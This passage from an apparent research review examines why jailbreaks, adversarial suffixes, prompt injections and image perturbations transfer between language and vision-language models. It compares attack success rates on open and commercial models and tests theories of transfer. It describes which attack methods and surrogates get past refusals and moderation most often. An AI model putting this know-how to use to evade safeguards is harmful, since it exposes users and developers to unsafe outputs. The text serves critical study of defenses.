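Some of the fine-tuned models seemed safe when they were not attacked. Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 7B to imitate Llama2-7B-Chat's responses. Without an attack, the resulting model responded harmfully to 0.20% of harmful requests across the five benchmarks, compared with 0.00% for Llama2-7B-Chat. Another model, trained on a dataset that included a few hundred safety demonstrations, did so for 2.10%. The rates were higher for Vicuna (12.02%) and Koala (20.41%), which had learned from the responses of larger aligned models. Evidently, a model can learn by imitation to refuse plain harmful requests and still comply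 when someone adds a suffix.

Preference optimisation may not be what made the difference. The Llama 2 comparison is the best evidence that it was, because Llama2-7B-Chat and the first two fine-tuned models start from the same base model. But Meta's safety training also involved far more data and effort than fine-tuning on a few hundred demonstrations, so the method isn't the only difference. The Starling models are weaker evidence because their developers built the first one on OpenChat-3.5, the fine-tuned model that also resisted transfer, so Starling may have inherited some of its robustness.

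### Semantic Representation Attack

*Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher transfer rates with readable text. The attack adds a few natural-looking words to a request and targets any reply with the intended harmful meaning, whereas GCG targets a reply with one fixed opening. It is therefore semantic in two of the senses described earlier, the readability of the input and the meaning of the output.

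The transfer test used 520 requests and gave each attack the same computing time. The table shows the results for texts prepared on Vicuna 7B in 60 seconds. The first row gives the rates for unaltered requests. Besides GCG, the comparison includes AutoDAN, which also writes readable prompts, and BEAST, a search designed for speed.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B (surrogate) | Vicuna 13B | Mistral 7B | Guanaco 7B |
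|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.38% | 1.92% | 21.15% | 97.31% |
| GCG | 73.65% | 5.19% | 24.81% | 99.23% |
| AutoDAN | 79.04% | 27.31% | 98.08% | 99.42% |
| BEAST | 93.65% | 19.23% | 45.58% | 99.81% |
| Semantic Representation Attack | 97.50% | 87.88% | 98.85% | 99.81% |

The Guanaco results don't help compare the attacks. The model answered 97.31% of the requests with no attack, so no method could add more than 2.69 points, and all of them score about 99%. Meade and colleagues measured a rise on Guanaco-7B, but they used different requests and a different judge. On Mistral, AutoDAN does almost as well as the new attack. The large gap is on Vicuna 13B, where the new attack raises the success rate by 86 points and GCG raises it by about three.

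Success on the surrogate doesn't explain this gap, because BEAST succeeded on Vicuna 7B almost as often as the new attack did, yet only about a fifth of its texts worked on Vicuna 13B. Giving GCG 60 seconds instead of 15 raised its success on the surrogate from 43.85% to 73.65%, but its success on Vicuna 13B rose only from 2.88% to 5.19%. Most of the additional search went into fitting the surrogate, as in the film-review example. The short time limit still puts GCG at a disadvantage, because it is a slow method that Meade and colleagues ran for up to 24 hours per suffix.

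Texts prepared on Mistral 7B unexpectedly worked better on Vicuna 13B than texts prepared on Vicuna 13B itself. With the same 60 seconds, the success rates were 98.65% and 93.08%, compared with 87.88% for texts prepared on the smaller Vicuna model. AutoDAN also did better when its texts were transferred from Mistral 7B than when it was run directly on Vicuna 13B.

Guanaco is an even stranger surrogate. It hardly refuses anything, so attacking it can't have revealed much about how to get past a refusal, yet texts prepared on it worked on Vicuna 13B 79.62% of the time. Lian and colleagues attribute the transfer to meanings that models represent in similar ways, but a general weakness in Vicuna could also explain the results in the table. Many small additions of this kind may weaken its refusals whichever model they come from. Adding fluent words chosen without regard to any model's reply would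 have been a useful control.

It is also unclear how well the altered requests keep their meaning. The paper measures naturalness by perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict the text well, but fluent additions can still change a request's meaning.

### Direct attacks on open models

The paper's best-known figure, an average success rate of 89.41% over 18 open models, comes from attacking each model directly with access to its output probabilities, so it doesn't measure transfer. The same models answered 43.36% of the requests on average even without alteration, so the average ΔASR is about 46 points.

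Some of the remaining gain may come from classifier errors. The search stops when the HarmBench classifier labels a reply harmful, and HarmBench's standard evaluation uses the same classifier. Because the search can test up to 25,000 candidates, there are many chances for the classifier to mislabel a harmless reply and end the search early. One response presented as a success is a plainly sarcastic essay about the benefits of smoking.

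These direct results complicate the case for preference optimisation. GCG succeeded on 46.25% of requests against Llama 2 7B, compared with 1.50% for unaltered requests, so this model is much easier to attack directly than Meade and colleagues' tests suggest. However, HarmBench's version of GCG prepares a separate suffix for each request, while Meade and colleagues wanted one suffix for all 25.

Preference optimisation also doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests, even when they are unaltered. Zephyr 7B, which its developers trained with DPO for helpfulness, answered 84.50% of unaltered requests. Starling 7B answered 76.00%, although Starling-7B-β answered only about 1% in Meade and colleagues' tests, which used other requests and perhaps a later version of the model. The behaviour that the preference comparisons reward probably matters more than the training method. A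 model trained to prefer helpful answers is unlikely to start refusing if the comparisons include no harmful requests.

### The 2026 extension and GPT-5

*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan et al., 2026) extends the tests to 26 open models and adds a version called SRA+, which uses Vicuna as a surrogate for models that are hard to search directly. Across the 26 models, the original attack averages 84.43% and SRA+ averages 99.71%, compared with 35.66% for unaltered requests. SRA+ improves most over the original attack on Llama 2, where it raises the results on the three sizes from 30.33%, 19.00% and 17.33% to 100%.

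The paper describes the SRA+ results as evidence of transfer from Vicuna, but it lists them with the direct attacks, and each search may run for 2,500 steps. If the search checks its candidates on the target before stopping, SRA+ is a hybrid attack and 99.71% is not a pure transfer rate. Comparing that figure with the 87.88% for Vicuna 13B would be a mistake.

The tests on closed models explicitly measure transfer, and their attack success rates are much lower. PAIR and its branching version, TAP, normally use the target's replies to improve their prompts. GCG-T is a version of GCG made for transfer.

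| Attack | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.33% | 0.00% |
| GCG-T | 31.33% | 0.00% |
| PAIR | 41.00% | 0.00% |
| TAP | 43.33% | 0.00% |
| Semantic Representation Attack | 44.33% | 1.67% |
| SRA+ | 46.67% | 18.67% |

The benchmark has 300 requests, so the worst-case margin of error by Souly and colleagues' formula is nearly five points. Neither version of the attack is therefore clearly better than TAP on GPT-4.1, where the increase over unaltered requests is about 28 to 30 points. GCG's gibberish suffixes add 15 points on GPT-4.1, compared with three on Vicuna 13B.

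On GPT-5, SRA+ is the only attack with more than a handful of successes. The paper reports success rates of 1.67%, 16.67%, 18.67% and 16.00% for four values of one search setting. Picking the best of the four after testing them on GPT-5 overstates the attack's success rate, but only slightly, because the last three rates are close. The results also suggest that this setting accounts for most of the gain over the original attack, whose success rate was also 1.67%.

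Lian and colleagues think 18.67% understates the vulnerability of the model itself. They say GPT-5 often began to answer before a separate filter on Microsoft's Azure service blocked the output. The error message they reproduce doesn't quite support this, because it reports that the *prompt* triggered the content policy. If the filter acted on the prompt, GPT-5 may never have received the request, and how it would have responded is unknown.

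### Suffixes from Qwen3-4B

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, also found little transfer to recent commercial models with a different kind of attack, *prompt injection*. The attacker hides an instruction in material that a model reads while working for a user, such as an email, to make the model do something the user never asked for. The aim is an action, such as sending a message or moving money, that the model may have no reason to refuse in itself. Success is easier to judge because the test environment checks whether the message was sent or the money moved, which avoids the errors of using a model as judge.

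Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG to surround the hidden instruction with strings of tokens optimized on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. To test transfer, they chose 20 combinations of user task and attacker's goal on which the attack had worked at least sometimes, and ran the attack texts unchanged on seven other models. Each text had been optimized for either a single combination or a whole set of tasks.

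| Target | Text prepared for one task | Text prepared for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Texts prepared for many tasks did worse than single-task texts on the surrogate but better on every other Qwen model. On Qwen3-32B they kept about three quarters of their original success rate, compared with 40% for the single-task texts. Preparing texts for varied tasks seems to make the search less likely to rely on quirks of one model in one situation, much as using an ensemble of surrogates does.

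The transfer rates within the Qwen family probably overstate how much the added tokens contribute. Without them, Qwen3-4B still followed the hidden instruction about 25% of the time in one of the four test settings and 20% in another, though almost never in the other two. The transfer test used combinations on which the attack had already worked, which favours the easier ones. It also has no matching baseline for the larger Qwen models, so it can't show how often they would have followed the instruction without the added tokens.

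The attack largely failed outside the family, and Hofer and colleagues conclude that these suffixes are mostly specific to one family. However, every target outside the family was also a commercial model from a leading developer. GPT-5 is hard to attack even directly. When TAP targeted GPT-5 and used another copy of GPT-5 to write the attacks, it succeeded in less than 5% of trials. A weak model from another family would have been a better test of whether the family boundary matters. The transfer test also covers only GCG's strings, and TAP's readable instructions might have transferred better.

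### JailBound's transfer table

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do include weaker models from other families in *JailBound*. Their attack starts from readable jailbreak prompts, adjusts part of each one numerically on a surrogate, and turns the result back into text. They prepared two versions of 169 prompts on Qwen2.5-14B and sent them to other models without further changes.

The table gives the average success rate of the two versions. The first column of figures is for the readable prompts before adjustment, and the last column is for prompts adjusted on the target itself.

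| Target | Before adjustment | Transferred from Qwen2.5-14B | Adjusted on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 29.5% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 36.2% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 41.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.1% | 44.4% | 42.5% |
| Yi-6B | 33.8% | 56.3% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.4% | 60.6% | 63.4% |

Qwen models aren't clearly easier to attack than other targets. Qwen3.5-9B has the highest transfer rate, but Qwen2.5-7B, a close relative of the surrogate, is slightly below Mistral-7B. Most of the variation between models was present before the adjustment. The adjustment adds 20 to 25 points on all five open models (the second column minus the first), with gains of 23 and 25 on the two Qwen models. Yi-6B reaches 56.3% in large part because a third of the prompts already worked on it before the adjustment.

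Success on the surrogate was also a poor guide to transfer, and an attacker who kept only the prompts that did best there would have chosen the set that transferred worse. The version with the higher success rate on the surrogate, Qwen2.5-14B (71.6% against 48.4%), had the lower rate on every transfer target. On Yi-6B, for example, it succeeded 48.1% of the time, against 64.5% for the other version.

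These figures may be unreliable for several reasons. In the main comparison of direct attacks, the success rates of the two versions differ by exactly 14.4 points for eight of the 11 models, which is very unlikely in separate measurements. The transfer results don't show this pattern, but the baselines in their first column come from the same table as the direct results. The paper also lists a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a size that Google offered for Gemma 2 but not in the original Gemma 3 release. The paper's judge is given only the response, not the request, so it can count an unpleasant reply as a success even if it doesn't answer the question.

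Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in both of the last two studies, at 20.8% in one and below 2% in the other. The results may differ because one attack used mostly readable jailbreaks and a model as judge, while the other used strings of tokens and checked for completed actions. JailBound has no baseline for Claude, so some of the 20.8% may also come from prompts that would have worked unadjusted. Wu and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of filters, model size and safety training on the commercial services.

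None of the closed models in these tests came out in 2026. The newest target in JailBound's table is Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, so results on it are weak evidence of how the large commercial models released since would respond.

### Transfer "across architectures"

The classifier experiments included both LSTMs and BERT, which process sentences in quite different ways. Nearly all the chatbots tested here are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the tokens before it. The differences between them, in size, tokenizer, training and sometimes layer details, are much smaller.

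Many of the models are also closely related. The 26 open models in Lian and colleagues' extension come from roughly four families (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Baichuan). Vicuna, Koala and Orca 2 were all fine-tuned from Llama models, while OpenChat, Starling and Zephyr started from Mistral 7B. As an example of transfer between "architecturally distant" models, the 2025 paper cites texts prepared on Guanaco 7B that worked on Vicuna 13B, but both are fine-tuned Llama models with essentially the same design and the same tokenizer.

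Training data also overlaps, even between developers. Vicuna was trained on conversations that users had with ChatGPT, so when Zou and colleagues transferred suffixes from Vicuna to GPT-3.5, they were attacking the model that Vicuna had learned to imitate. Transfer is much easier in this case than between two unrelated chatbots.

Architecture doesn't predict the results well. Suffixes failed to transfer between Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat, which have nearly the same design. Texts from Qwen3-4B worked on Qwen3-235B about a quarter of the time, although only the larger model is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Readable texts also transferred from Mistral to Vicuna 13B even though the two models use different tokenizers, the largest obstacle to transfer between classifiers in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

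Most of these tests are therefore better described as "across model families" than "across architectures". Even that label combines several differences, because models from separate developers usually differ in pretraining data, safety training and filters all at once. Meade and colleagues come closest to isolating one of these differences by training the same Llama 2 base model in different ways. None of these studies trains different architectures on the same data with the same safety training.

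## Similar input-output behaviour as an explanation

If two models gave the same output for every input, any text that fooled one would fool the other. Real models agree only in part, so researchers have tried to identify which similarities make an attack transfer. Their first explanations came from experiments on images and malware, but each explanation has consequences for text.

### Features that people ignore

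Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that models trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it still does so after the worst permitted change to each input:

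$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make to $x$. A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since both improve accuracy.

To show that non-robust features exist, the researchers took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each picture slightly so that a standard classifier mistook it for another class. They then relabelled the picture with that class, so every dog might be labelled "cat" while still looking like a dog. New classifiers trained only on these pictures classified 43.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Classifiers that relied on what people could see in the training pictures would have learned the wrong labels, so the new classifiers must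 have learned from the perturbations. Those perturbations therefore contain patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues also used this experiment to test transfer. They made the relabelled pictures with a ResNet-50 and trained five other architectures on them. The architectures that learned most from the pictures were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. The test covers only five architectures, but it measures similarity separately from transfer. The researchers also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. They cite Nakkiran, who built perturbations designed not to transfer and found that a classifier couldn't learn anything useful from them.

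For text, the permitted changes are rewordings, and a non-robust feature might be a word whose link to a label disappears when a synonym replaces it. Models trained on texts with the same accidental links should then share weaknesses, and an attacker should be able to find some of these weaknesses without using a model. Yuan and colleagues' results with rules based on word counts fit this prediction well on film reviews, but the rules worked only half as often on AG News, so word counts can't be the full explanation.

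*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that the non-robust features of image networks rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. Something similar is probably true of words, since a classifier may use an accidental clue such as "toilet" in the same way as a real one such as "mediocre".

### Gradients that point the same way

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much of an attack carries over. Let $\nabla\hat\ell$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the input, and $\nabla\ell$ the target's. If the attacker takes a small step of length $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

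$$\Delta\ell = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat\ell^{\top}\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat\ell\|} = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access to the target would step along its own gradient and gain $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell\|$, so $\cos\theta$ is the share of the damage that survives the transfer. The other factor, $\|\nabla\ell\|$, depends only on the target. A target with steep gradients is easy to damage from any well-aligned surrogate.

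Transfer also depends on the surrogate's stability. If retraining the surrogate on a fresh sample of data changes its loss a lot, an attack may exploit a weakness that exists only in that copy. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates generally transferred better on handwritten digits and Android malware. The malware test is closer to text because its 5,000 features are all yes-or-no properties of an app, such as whether it requests a certain permission. The attacker could add up to 30 of these features but couldn't remove any.

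The formula can't be applied directly to two language models, because each has its own embedding space and their gradients are not comparable. We can instead compare how the same word changes affect each model. In the invented film review about a wonderful cast and a moving ending, the surrogate relied most on "wonderful" and "moving". If the effects of deleting words add up, deleting these two would lower the target's probability of "positive" by 0.12, about half the 0.25 drop from deleting "rescue" and "cast", the two words that matter most to the target. On this account, attacks should transfer better between text models the more the models rely on the same words.

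It is less clear that simple surrogates are better for text. Yuan and colleagues' safest surrogate against an unknown target was a BERT-type model, which is far more complex than a one-layer LSTM. But Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing complexity across learning algorithms, so this isn't a fair test of their claim. A fair test would compare copies of BERT trained with different amounts of regularisation.

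### Overlapping sets of adversarial changes

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted the perpendicular directions in which a small change to the input fools a network. For an average handwritten digit, they found about 44 directions that fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. With two convolutional networks, the numbers fell to 15 and two.

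They also measured the distance between the networks' decision boundaries, the points at which the predicted label changes. For one pair, a digit had to move an average of 1.64 units in an adversarial direction to cross the surrogate's boundary, and the two boundaries were only 0.32 units apart. A digit moved somewhat past the first boundary will therefore usually cross the second. This suggests that a text attack that stops as soon as the surrogate's label changes, as TextFooler does, should transfer worse than one that keeps going. SEP-Attack deliberately changes more words than it needs to and then restores some of them. It transferred much better than TextFooler, though the two attacks differ in many other ways.

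The counting experiment also works for discrete features. On a malware dataset, Tramèr and colleagues looked for separate groups of at most ten features that would fool a network when changed together. They found an average of 42 such groups per app, of which 22 transferred. Changing ten features at random had no such effect. The equivalent for text would be many separate sets of word swaps, each enough to flip the label. A long review can hold more such sets than a single sentence, so longer texts should give an attacker more chances of transfer. SEP-Attack succeeded more often on IMDB reviews than on short ones, but longer reviews also allow an attacker to change more words.

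Some of their perturbations needed no surrogate. Shifting digits along the line between the average 3 and the average 7 reduced a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. Yuan and colleagues' word-count rules are close to a text version of this attack, because both use only the difference between two classes in the data.

Tramèr and colleagues also built a case where transfer fails. They added two pixels to every image, with opposite signs in pictures of a 3 and the same sign in pictures of a 7. A linear model can't use these pixels because neither one identifies the digit by itself, but a quadratic model can multiply them and classify every image correctly. Both models were accurate and easy to fool, but the adversarial examples for one didn't fool the other. Negation creates a similar pattern in English, since "good" and "not bad" are favourable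 while "bad" and "not good" are unfavourable. A classifier that adds up one score per word can't learn that rule, so a rewrite that exploits another model's handling of "not" might leave its answer unchanged.

### Two networks with the same function

Adversarial images transfer between classifiers, and text jailbreaks sometimes transfer between chatbots. Yet two studies from 2024, one by Schaeffer and colleagues and the other by Rando and colleagues, found almost no transfer of image jailbreaks between *vision-language models*, which accept pictures as well as text. To explain this, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that changes to an input can transfer between models, but changes to a model's internal representation of the input can transfer only if the two models' representations are aligned.

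The argument begins with a network that computes $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$. Here $\phi(x)$ is the network's representation of the input, a vector of $H$ numbers, and $w$ is the set of weights that turns it into an output. A second network holds the same information in different coordinates, related to the first by an invertible matrix $Q$:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top}w.$$

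The two matrices cancel, so the outputs are identical:

$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w^{\top}QQ^{-1}\phi(x) = f(x).$$

This is true of every input, including altered ones. Any change to the input therefore does exactly the same harm to both networks.

Suppose instead that the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$. The second network's output becomes

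$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)+\delta) = f(x) + w\cdot Q\delta,$$

so the harm is the same only if $w\cdot Q\delta = w\cdot\delta$. For this to hold whatever $\delta$ the attacker chooses, $Q^{\top}w$ must equal $w$, which means that both networks read their outputs from the same direction in the representation. (The paper treats the two conditions as equivalent, but one particular $\delta$ can satisfy the first by luck.)

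A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let $w = (1, 0)$, let $Q$ be a rotation by 60 degrees, and suppose the attacker wants to raise the output. If $\phi(x) = (0.4, 0.3)$, the first network outputs 0.4. The second network represents the same input as about $(0.46, -0.20)$ and has weights of about $(0.50, -0.87)$, so it also outputs 0.4.

The most effective change of length 1 to the first network's representation is $\delta = (1, 0)$, and it raises the output to 1.4. Adding the same vector to the second network's representation raises its output only to 0.9, because

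$$w\cdot Q\delta = (1,0)\cdot\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Half of the attack's effect carries over. At 90 degrees, none would, and at larger angles the attack would push the output away from what the attacker wants. Now suppose the attacker finds a rewording that moves the first network's representation by $(1, 0)$. The same rewording moves the second network's representation by $Q^{-1}(1,0)$, or about $(0.50, -0.87)$. This change points in the same direction as the second network's weights, so that network's output also rises by 1.

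Real representations have thousands of dimensions. For the best attack on the first network, and a $Q$ that only rotates or reflects, the share of the harm that carries over is

$$R = \frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is now the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. If $Q$ is random, $R$ is positive half the time and negative half the time, and its average size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. With $H = 4096$, a common size for language models with seven or eight billion parameters, this is about 0.012. Roughly 1% of the harm survives, and in half of all cases it has the wrong sign.

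In Gupta and colleagues' formula, the average size of the harm is inversely proportional to the square root of the dimension, although they describe the harm as falling exponentially. The chance of a large effect does fall exponentially. By their bound, the probability that $|R|$ reaches 0.1 in 4096 dimensions is below three in a billion.

The result for inputs is true by definition, since identical functions make identical mistakes. The result for representations depends on the rotation being random, but two networks trained on similar data might develop coordinates that match more closely than they would under a random rotation.

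### Classifiers, soft prompts and vision-language models

To test the idea, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. All ten reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they behaved similarly on ordinary images. Perturbations of the input images worked almost as well on the other networks as on the networks they were made for. Perturbations of a hidden layer worked on the networks they were made for but rarely on the others, and neither a larger perturbation nor a larger ensemble of surrogates improved transfer. The first hidden layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks' representations had not diverged much by that layer.

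The input attacks may have had an unfair advantage. The limit on each pixel's change ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to replace much of the original picture, and a picture that really resembles another class would fool any good classifier.

For language models, Gupta and colleagues used *soft prompts*, vectors that an attacker inserts before a request's word embeddings. The vectors needn't match any words, so the attack changes the representation. Two models can share a soft prompt only if their embeddings have the same length, so the comparison was limited to eight models in three groups. The soft prompts mostly failed to increase harmful output on any model other than the one they were made for. They were also unreliable on that model, with results that varied widely between runs, and the researchers say this limits their conclusions. Their evidence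 for text attacks on language models came from Zou and colleagues, whose suffixes transferred much less consistently when Meade and colleagues tested them.

Soft prompts did transfer among 13 versions of one small Llama model (the original and copies saved while fine-tuning it on three datasets). The versions' representations of the same texts had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. This fits the alignment condition. But copies of one model also behave alike, so the test can't separate the effect of geometry from that of behaviour. The ResNet18 experiment separates them better, because those networks behaved similarly and hidden-layer attacks still failed to transfer between them.

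The last experiment used 16 vision-language models, each of which joins a vision encoder to an existing language model. The attackers prepared text suffixes on two surrogate models and tried them on the other 14, without any images. The success rate of a single attack ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Suffixes seemed to transfer better to models built on the same language model as the surrogates, while sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference. By contrast, Schaeffer and colleagues had seen little or no transfer of image jailbreaks between models from the same collection, even with eight surrogates at once.

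Gupta and colleagues attribute this contrast to how such models process pictures. A component called a projector converts the vision encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process alongside its word embeddings. These vectors needn't correspond to any words, so a picture in this form resembles a soft prompt. Different models' projectors produced dissimilar vectors for the same picture. When the researchers bypassed the projector and attacked its output vectors directly, the attacks did transfer.

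That account of pictures is an analogy and doesn't follow from the derivation. A picture is part of a vision-language model's input, so two such models that computed the same function would respond identically to an altered picture. The failed image jailbreaks imply that the models respond differently, possibly because of the projector.

### A rewritten sentence changes the input

A rewritten sentence has no such ambiguity. When an attacker replaces "a moving ending" with "a touching ending", they send the target a string of characters. The target splits the string into its own tokens, looks up its own embeddings and computes its own representation. In the notation above, the attacker changes $x$, and each model applies its own $\phi$.

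This is true even if the attacker used the surrogate's internals to find the rewrite. SemAttack and GCG use the surrogate's gradients, and JailBound adjusts numbers inside the surrogate, but all three must produce text that another model can take as input. Despite its name, the Semantic Representation Attack also changes only the input. It can succeed on other models whose coordinates don't match the surrogate's, as long as the models respond to the same wording in similar ways.

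Converting the attack back into text therefore removes one obstacle to transfer but doesn't guarantee it. The suffixes in the vision-language experiment were also text, but had no effect on some models.

### Models that only partly agree

No two independently trained models compute the same function. Write the target as $\tilde f = f + g$, where $f$ is the surrogate and $g$ is the difference between them. A rewrite from $x$ to $x'$ then changes the target's output by

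$$\tilde f(x') - \tilde f(x) = \big[f(x') - f(x)\big] + \big[g(x') - g(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is the attack's effect on the surrogate, and transfer depends on whether the second bracket cancels that effect. In the invented film review, the surrogate's probability of "positive" fell by 0.44, but the target's fell by only 0.06. The gap between the models therefore grew by 0.38, which cancelled most of the attack's effect. Such cancellation is more likely when the attack overfits to the surrogate.

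Agreement on ordinary inputs doesn't reliably show how similarly two models behave on adversarial ones. Two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time disagree on at most 10% of the test set, but that limit doesn't apply to texts an attacker constructs. On AG News, rewrites made with PWWS transferred less than half the time even between classifiers of the same architecture. Refusals aren't reliable evidence either, since Meade and colleagues' fine-tuned models could refuse plain harmful requests and still comply when an adversarial suffix was added.

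The explanation also risks becoming circular. If "similar behaviour" includes similar behaviour on adversarial texts, saying that it causes transfer only restates that the attacks transfer. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this by measuring what each architecture learned from the relabelled pictures. For text, agreement between models on random synonym swaps could serve the same purpose if the attacks were prepared separately.

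### O-Attack and transferable images

In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much better transfer with images. Their method, O-Attack, slightly alters a photograph so that a model describes a different picture chosen by the attacker. They prepared the alterations on three versions of CLIP, an open model that matches images with captions, and tested them on 24 multimodal models. The average success rate was 77.1% on ten recent commercial models, including GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and 81.7% on the other 14. The lowest rate for any model was 49.2%.

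Transfer depends on the size of the alteration. On six of the commercial models, halving the permitted change to each pixel lowered the average from 81.4% to 47.7%. Transfer depends even more on the method, since one of the older attacks in the comparison averaged only 2.1% on the ten commercial models. Failure to transfer can therefore reflect a weak attack as well as a difference between models, and this could be true of the earlier image jailbreaks.

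However, O-Attack mostly tests whether the target misperceives an image, whereas a jailbreak has to make the target answer a request that it would normally refuse. A language model compared the target's descriptions of the altered photograph and the chosen picture, and counted a similarity above 0.5 as a success. Each alteration also had to work for only one photograph and one chosen picture, while the failed jailbreaks used a single image for many requests. Gupta and colleagues had already noted that the visual attacks known to transfer tended to have narrower aims of this kind.

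Nie and colleagues ran one safety-related test, in which models had to judge whether pictures were unsafe. Averaged over four kinds of unsafe content, GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of the original pictures but only 9.1% of those that O-Attack altered. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. In the examples shown, the models described harmless scenes, so they seem to have misread the pictures. That is a serious failure for a moderation system, but it doesn't show that an image can override a refusal.

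These results show that attacks through images can transfer between multimodal models. They are consistent with the derivation, because O-Attack alters pixels and each target computes its own representation of them. Models that have all learned to describe photographs may respond to many of the same visual patterns, much as Ilyas and colleagues proposed for classifiers.

O-Attack also does not show that the alignment condition holds. Nie and colleagues found similar representations in CLIP and two open target models, but they measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is unaffected by rotations. If one model's representations were an exact random rotation of another's, CKA would be a perfect 1, but a change to a 4096-dimensional representation would keep only about 1% of its effect in the other model. Gupta and colleagues found CKA scores as high as 0.99 between some independently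 developed language models, and soft prompts mostly failed to transfer between models of this kind.

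## Similar internal representations as an explanation

A rewritten text can transfer between two models whose internal coordinates don't match, because each model computes its own representation of the text. But transfer might still depend on whether the models place the same texts near one another. Angell and colleagues propose this explanation for jailbreaks. They suppose that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how a model represents its input. A second model that represents texts similarly should have a similar flaw, so the jailbreak should work on it too. They don't identify the flaw, but they test the prediction that the more similarly two models represent texts, the more jailbreaks they will share.

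### Counting shared neighbours

Angell and colleagues compare models by *mutual k-nearest-neighbour similarity*, which they adapted from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). Both models process the same $n$ prompts. For each prompt, the experimenter finds the $k$ other prompts with the closest representations and draws a link to each of them. If $G$ and $G'$ are the two models' sets of links, the similarity is the number of links they share divided by the number that appear in either set:

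$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}.$$

Here is an invented example with five writing tasks and $k = 2$.

| Prompt | Nearest two in model A | Nearest two in model B | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | soup, menu | soup, letter | 1 |
| Soup recipe | bread, menu | bread, letter | 1 |
| Restaurant menu | soup, bread | poem, letter | 0 |
| Letter | poem, menu | poem, menu | 2 |
| Poem | letter, menu | letter, menu | 2 |

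Each model has 10 links, and six of them are the same in both. That makes 10 + 10 − 6 = 14 different links in total, so the similarity is 6/14, or about 0.43. Most of the differences involve the menu, which model A places with the recipes and model B places with the letter and the poem.

Huh and colleagues divide by $k$ instead, which gives the share of neighbours in common, here 6/10. A value of $s$ on their scale corresponds to $s/(2-s)$ on Angell and colleagues' scale, so values from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

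Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated models share, on average, $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbours. In the example that is 2/4, or five of the 10 links, so sharing six is barely better than chance. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 prompts and $k = 100$, which lowers the chance level to 1%, or about 0.005 on their scale.

They used harmless instructions from the public Alpaca dataset as prompts, so that the measure wouldn't depend on how the models refuse. They took each prompt's representation at its last token, four fifths of the way through the layers. They chose that depth because similarity there predicted transfer best, so similarity would probably be a somewhat worse predictor on new models.

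### The platonic representation hypothesis

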